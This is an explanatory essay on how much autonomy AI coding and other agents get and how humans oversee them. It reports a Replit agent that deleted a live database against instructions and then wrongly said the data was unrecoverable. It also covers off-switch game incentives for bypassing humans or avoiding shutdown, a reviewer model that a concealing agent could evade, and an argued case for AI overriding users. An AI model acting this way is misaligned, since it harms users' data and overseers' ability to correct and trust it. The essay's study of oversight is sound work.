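In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts at the time, the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. When asked for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked", though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

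Lemkin had set the agent's level of autonomy as low as he could with instructions alone. But the agent still had access that let it delete the database, so in practice the level was much higher. In the ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, he had authority over the agent without the ability to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, a change that doesn't rely on the agent obeying instructions.

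Current tools do more to enforce limits that users state in chat. If a Claude Code user writes "don't push" in auto mode, a classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban may be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode. Telling the agent in chat to stop asking for permission doesn't change the mode, according to *Choose a permission mode*, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation.

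| Limit | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't touch the live database", written in chat | The agent and, in auto mode, the classifier | The agent ignores it, or the sentence drops out of the conversation |
| A deny rule | Claude Code | The agent writes the command in a form that the rule doesn't match |
| A database account that can only read | The database | The agent finds or receives the password to another account |

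Even limits in the operating system can have gaps. Vaughan reports that until a recent release, Codex's sandbox on Linux and Windows let the agent access files whenever the software couldn't determine whether the policy allowed it. The sandbox now blocks access in those cases.

### What experienced users do

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had used it at least 750 times, according to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5 per cent for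 people with about ten sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupted it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*.

Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users interrupted more often during complex tasks, which is consistent with that shift. Watching may be better oversight, because a person who isn't reading every command can think about whether the agent is solving the right problem.

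Experienced users may instead have stopped checking what the agent does. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop it only by interrupting. She may therefore be stopping the agent less often than before, even though she interrupts it more. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

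A person's ability to supervise an agent also depends on how fast it acts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. Someone who glances at the screen every few minutes can notice that an agent has spent half an hour on the wrong approach, but has almost no chance of stopping a command that deletes a database in a second.

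### Testing the people who approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they did object when asked about the direction of the work.

Many users also avoided permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About 43 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Another 5 per cent allowed every command. A user with such a rule may still be in manual mode, so the mode's name no longer describes how much the agent can do alone.

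To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. Anthropic's totals imply the following results:

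| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Adding the tester's judgement to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands. But a person who sees three requests a day may read them more carefully than one who sees a hundred, so human approval may still be useful as a second check.

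The experiment has limits. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic, which sells the product, benefits if people let it run longer. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier would have blocked harmless commands. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

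The test with the planted command also involved people approving requests, not people watching an agent work. To decide between the two readings of Anthropic's usage data, researchers would have to plant a dangerous action in a session that someone is supposed to be monitoring and check whether that person interrupts in time.

### Reviewers who approve more and write less

An independent study examines a later checkpoint, the pull request. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents on the platform GitHub. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the first tenth with the last:

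| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Reviewers had not simply become more lenient. In the same projects, their approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. The median wait for a response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between the first and second halves of their reviews. Yu and colleagues think the wait was mostly time in a queue.

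Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers learned from experience that the code was good, a growing workload wore them down, or they approved out of habit. They favour habit under a growing workload, because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers who read just as carefully would also comment less if the code had improved, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. There is some evidence against it, since approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date, whereas better agents should have affected everyone at about the same time. But experienced reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent, so the code they reviewed could still have improved.

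A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for earlier signs of habituation in the wording of about 26,900 comments from the same data. Software that compares the meaning of sentences found gradual changes in individual reviewers' style that standard measures of language missed. This method could eventually help a company notice a tired reviewer. The follow-up can't confirm the first study's explanation, though, because it covers the same reviewers.

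Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking a sample after a long run of approvals, and showing people their own approval rates next to later defects. The last idea would help most with the unanswered question of whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

### A second model as the reviewer

OpenAI's alternative to constantly asking the user for permission is to send the requests to a separate agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where nobody reviews them. Without this reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user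 in the other three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewing agent from the working agent because the working agent may treat a request for approval as another obstacle to get around. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. The researchers also found that people could mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, which could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

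A company that uses a reviewing agent could describe every risky action as "approved", even though no person had looked at it. Human control then depends mainly on the people who wrote the reviewer's policy and set the sandbox's boundaries.

### Who endorses hundreds of steps?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of control on philosophical grounds. It argues that an agent is no longer useful if a person has to approve every step, but that a person who only looks at the overall pattern afterwards may be too late. It concludes that people should do much of their overseeing before the agent starts.

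In one example, an agent manages a professor's correspondence and declines meetings, each for a good reason such as a scheduling conflict. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor might have approved each refusal, but she would object to the pattern because she considers supervising students an important part of her job. A coding agent can fail in the same way if it fixes 40 bugs by adding 40 special cases to one file. Every fix passes its tests, but by the end nobody can maintain the program.

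Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to write down a "normative agenda" in advance. It has four kinds of content, which for the online shop might look like this:

- purposes: fix faults in the checkout;
- boundaries: don't change customer records;
- considerations: prefer a fix that other developers can understand, even if it takes longer;
- escalation triggers: stop and ask if the fix would change a price.

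She then lets the agent work, inspects the results and improves the agenda for next time. In tracking terms, the agenda contains her more distal reasons, such as keeping the program maintainable, which will not appear in an approval request for a single command. She endorses the agenda and whatever she has inspected rather than each of the hundreds of steps.

Writing an agenda doesn't make an agent follow it, just as declaring a freeze didn't protect Lemkin's database. Baum and colleagues say an agenda needs a mechanism that makes the agent respond to it, and they call for training, restrictions built into the agent, and outside barriers such as sandboxes.

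They also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that tracking can't show who controls a machine if moral reasons are the same for everyone. The professor's reasons enter the agenda through her roles. She has a duty to these students because she supervises them, so an agent that follows the agenda responds to *her* reasons. This works if one person clearly holds the role, but it is harder to apply to a shared codebase, where a dozen developers, a security team and the agent's manufacturer have all written some of the instructions.

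Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", which means the person in charge has to explain and justify what the agent did even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This is a weaker demand than blame, and it gives an injured party someone to ask for an explanation. But it is fair only if she really had that opportunity. The first time someone starts bypass mode, Claude Code shows a dialog asking her to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and it saves her answer for later sessions. She has accepted responsibility, as tracing requires, but the dialog can't show that she understands what the agent might do.

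Another difficulty is that the agenda moves much of the human work to inspection. In software, a large part of inspection is reviewing pull requests, and Yu and colleagues found that people comment less and approve more as they review more of them. Planning ahead can reduce the number of decisions, but somebody still has to examine the remaining ones carefully.

### When the organisation sets the limit

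A company's developers may not have the final say over which permission mode their coding agent uses. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto and bypass modes for everyone in the company, and a session already in auto mode leaves it when the new setting arrives. *Running Codex safely* describes the settings OpenAI applies to its own employees, which require Codex to stay in its sandbox and get approval before contacting unfamiliar websites. Such restrictions prevent a developer who is tired of approval requests or late for a deadline from giving the agent full access.

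Such a limit restricts only how much autonomy the agent can have, as does the minimum human role that Amoroso and Tamburrini want for weapons. The developer can still switch to manual mode whenever she wants more control. Anthropic also stops a project's settings file from starting a session in auto or bypass mode, so a developer who downloads somebody else's code doesn't unknowingly accept that person's choice of autonomy level.

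Organisations can raise an agent's level of autonomy as well as limit it. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its staff no longer have to maintain their own lists of permitted commands, but many of them probably didn't choose how autonomously their agents now work. The manufacturer can also raise the level. When Anthropic changed the default, it gave users who had never picked a mode a more autonomous agent and notified them once. One notice may not be enough, since almost half the participants in the firefighting experiment didn't notice a difference in autonomy between two robots.

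Zheng and colleagues hold that an organisation should never allow an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to take responsibility for. They also expect that once people stop supervising individual steps, failures will come more often from badly chosen goals and limits than from mistakes in execution. Responsibility should then shift towards whoever chose those limits.

Suppose an administrator makes auto mode the default and leaves the password to the live database in a settings file included in every developer's project. Auto mode normally allows an agent to read such a file and use a password with the service it belongs to. A developer asks her agent to clean up some test data, but the agent connects to the live database and the classifier fails to block the deletion. The log shows her name and her request. She should explain what she asked for, but the administrator could have prevented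 the loss by giving developers' agents an account that can't delete live data.

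## Systems that set their own level of autonomy

Claude Code changes its own permission mode only to give the user more control. Hundreds of US Air Force F-16 fighters carry software that does the opposite. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground, steers it away, and then gives control back.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, describes how an automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot. The student passed out during a turn of more than 8 g, and within seconds his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, in another aircraft, could only shout over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the F-16 rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

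### Why pilots accept it

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system starts a recovery when the predicted path touches the ground on that map and continues it until the aircraft is clear.

The designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept pulling them up for no reason.

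To find out what pilots would tolerate, engineers asked them to fly towards the ground, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rate their anxiety. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that the resulting rule lets the software act no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. A pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then.

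A warning alone would interfere less, but earlier ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of such crashes in fighters. Pilots turned off warnings that came too often, and a disoriented or unconscious pilot couldn't respond to them. Niedober and colleagues asked people which level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale they would accept for this system. Most pilots and engineers chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then always informs the human.

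In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin repeated its figures as a minimum in December 2026, when it announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

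The exact totals depend on what counts as a save. Popular Science reports that in two incidents in 2020, unconscious F-16 pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The F-22 has a different version of the system. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin is certain of only one. Even so, it is hard to see how the student in Shapiro's article could have survived without the software.

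Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was the lack of false alarms. The pilots also liked that the system used a manoeuvre they had trained to make themselves, and that two arrows on the display moved towards each other as a recovery approached. These were experienced testers who had seen the system work many times, so an ordinary pilot might take longer to trust it. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a pilot who expects the software to save him may fly more recklessly.

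Pilots can override Auto GCAS or switch it off, so the arrangement is mixed-initiative overall. But an unconscious pilot can do neither, so only the machine can change the level of autonomy. This is the strongest case for machine-initiative because the trigger is narrow and measurable, the action is brief, and the pilot almost certainly wants to avoid a crash.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent that handles a company's accounts has no trigger as clear as the approaching ground. It may have to judge whether a payment is unusual enough to ask about, and that judgement may be wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a machine has a reason to let a person stop it.

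In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

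Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value. E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and the zero is the value of the robot switching itself off.

If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. She stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

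To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A human who never errs lets the good action through and blocks the bad one, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

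0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The table compares this with a robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good:

| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 6 − 10e | 9.5 − 10e |
| Waiting pays only if e is below | 0.4 | 0.05 |

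In both columns, the robot should hand over the decision if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

A robot has more reason to wait for a human when a mistake would do more harm. If a bad action loses 100 points instead of 10, a robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good should wait for any human who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time. A designer who wants an agent to ask before irreversible actions can therefore make it weigh the possible harm properly, without making it doubt everything.

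The original result also assumes that asking carries no penalty. For the robot that is 95 per cent sure, even a perfect human adds only half a point, so a small penalty for interrupting or waiting, like those in the Electric Elves calculations, would make it act alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch. Their simple model of human error assumes that mistakes are more common when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

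### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best plan can then be for the robot to bypass the human, even when the human reasons perfectly.

In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

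| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does better by leaving the user out of the decision about old code, even though both want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

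The problem disappears if the assistant can tell her which code it has. She then allows only the two combinations that work, and the average is (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. An approval request should therefore include both what the machine has found out and the action it wants to take. But Garber and colleagues also show that allowing only limited communication, or giving the human more information, sometimes means that the assistant defers to her less under the best plan.

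### Four separate risks

An overconfident machine will consult humans too rarely. Suppose the action in the first example has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but the robot puts it at 95 per cent, and the human errs one time in ten. Waiting is actually worth 5 and acting at once is worth 2, but the robot calculates that waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9. It therefore acts without consulting the human, who could have corrected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, and that one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

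A well-calibrated machine can still have an incentive to finish its task. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both off-switch papers, points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. A much weaker incentive can also stop it from waiting for a human's decision. Suppose the robot correctly believes that the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, and the human errs one time in five. Waiting is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so it should wait. Now suppose its training has added 5 points for any action it completes. Acting at once scores 2 + 5 = 7. If it waits, the action goes ahead 56 per cent of the time, which scores 4 + 0.56 × 5 = 6.8, so it acts at once. Developers who reward agents for finished work could create such a bonus unintentionally.

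The scope of the work can also widen gradually. An agent correcting one invoice may open the supplier's record, find an old address, update it, and write to the supplier to confirm the change. Each step follows sensibly from the last, and none looks like a change in the level of autonomy. AI agents have already exceeded their assigned scope, sometimes by changing systems that people had told them to leave alone. The off-switch game can't represent this well because it contains only one action and one decision. Auto GCAS avoids the problem because it performs only one task.

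Finally, the person may lose the ability to notice when something goes wrong. If an agent asks only when it judges that it should, its supervisor learns about the work mostly through those questions. A week without questions could mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent didn't recognise what did. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an assistant with incomplete human oversight can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes. A supervisor needs some information that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a random sample of the decisions it made without asking.

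Recent evidence on how well agents choose when to ask is limited. Anthropic's count of Claude Code's clarifying questions doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and the company's test with planted commands measured a separate classifier rather than the agent doing the work.

A better test would give an agent a mix of tasks, including some it should not finish without consulting a person, and count both the questions it failed to ask and those it asked unnecessarily. The test should include cases where the agent is confident but wrong, because an agent that relies on its own confidence to decide when to ask won't ask in those cases.

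### The case for a machine that refuses

A machine that always defers has drawbacks too. In the first example, if the human is wrong half the time, waiting for her is worth 1 point and acting at once is worth 2. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should sometimes override the people they work with. Her model is the guide dog, which is trained to refuse its handler's command to cross the road when a car is coming.

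Mirsky draws on a five-step procedure for deciding when to disobey:

1. Know the standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants now.
3. Infer how the handler plans to achieve it.
4. Check whether the plan conflicts with either kind of goal.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction.

The third step lets a machine object early. A robot guide might recognise that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage. It could then suggest a different route while the user still has time to consider it, instead of refusing to cross once they reach the kerb.

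Excessive compliance can also do harm when nobody is in physical danger. Mirsky's example is a version of ChatGPT that agreed with users too readily. OpenAI later added checks for this fault to its testing. When a user asks an assistant to review a bad plan, it serves her poorly if it approves the plan because she seems confident.

These arguments support refusing more strongly than taking over. A guide dog that stands still prevents one action and leaves its handler free to choose another. Mirsky also wants some machines to take control for a limited time, as a dog does when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. As an example of higher autonomy, she imagines a warehouse robot breaking through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. If the robot is wrong about the fire, it will have moved explosives out of the area designed to contain them.

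In one of her milder examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This could easily be a mistake, because a lawyer may have left the error in deliberately, perhaps when quoting somebody else's contract. Although the software is better at grammar, the lawyer knows better why the words are there. The software should make its warning harder to overlook and leave the text alone.

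Mirsky argues that research should start with machines that share their users' goals, that the boundaries of the machines' independence should be clear, and that human designers should keep ultimate control over when a machine may override someone. She also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey and get it to override its own safeguards, and she recognises that responsibility becomes harder to assign. Giving designers ultimate control leaves part of that problem unsolved, because they are usually not the users whom the machine overrides.

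### Who may raise the level

One simple remedy is to let a system lower its own level of autonomy but let only a person raise it. An unsure agent could then stop and ask, but it couldn't decide that it no longer needed to ask. This directly addresses an agent's overconfidence about its own permissions, though the agent can still make bad decisions within the level it has.

The rule works well where stopping is harmless. It works badly where handing back control is itself dangerous:

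| Situation | If the machine simply hands back control | What it should do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent is unsure about deleting a file | The work waits | Nothing else is usually necessary |
| A motorway car meets heavy rain | The driver may be looking at a film | Keep driving until she takes over, or stop safely |
| A surgical robot meets unexpected bleeding | The surgeon may not be ready to operate | Call the surgeon and follow a tested plan until she confirms control |
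| An F-16 is about to crash and its pilot is unconscious | Nobody can fly it | Take over, climb, then return control |

The car and the surgical robot need a different definition of lowering the level of autonomy. The machine has to either keep the situation safe until a person takes over or reach a safe state by itself, as Regulation 157 generally requires of cars.

The F-16 needs an exception to the rule, because the software must raise its own level of autonomy to save the pilot. People can define such exceptions in advance if they can specify the trigger, test it thoroughly and limit how long the machine keeps control. They must also plan how the machine returns control. The pilots in 2020 woke up during the recovery, but another pilot might stay unconscious and get back an aircraft he couldn't fly, though it would be heading away from the ground.

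General AI agents rarely have triggers that are this easy to test. An agent told to "take over if the user is about to make a serious mistake" would have to decide what counts as a mistake. Developers should be much more willing to let these agents refuse or warn than to let them take over.

A one-way rule also has a loophole, because a machine can influence the person who is allowed to raise the level. An agent that asks about every trivial step may lead its user to choose a setting with fewer questions, even if nobody designed it to do so. It would help if each increase expired, because the user would have to decide again after seeing the results.

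Limits set outside the system are more reliable against overconfidence. A restricted account, for example, blocks a payment no matter how sure the agent is that the payment is right. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an independent body would issue to tell other developers and agents how autonomously an agent behaves. Even a very capable agent could hold a certificate for a low level of autonomy. Because a certificate only describes an agent, it needs to be combined with an access control or a contract that stops the agent from exceeding its certified level. The agent also needs a new assessment when its tools change.

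Developers can also write rules about agreed scope, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The user who wants one invoice corrected could agree with the agent that it may read the supplier's record but must ask before changing it or contacting anyone. This is the most flexible remedy, because an agent can apply a rule about scope to situations that nobody listed. It is also the easiest to break by accident, because the model that may have misjudged the task must also recognise when it has reached the limit of its scope.

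The choice between these remedies should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. An agreement about scope may be enough for a draft letter that the user will read before sending. For an irreversible payment or deletion, the organisation should add a limit that the agent can't change, and the person who sets that limit should receive a record of every attempt to exceed it.
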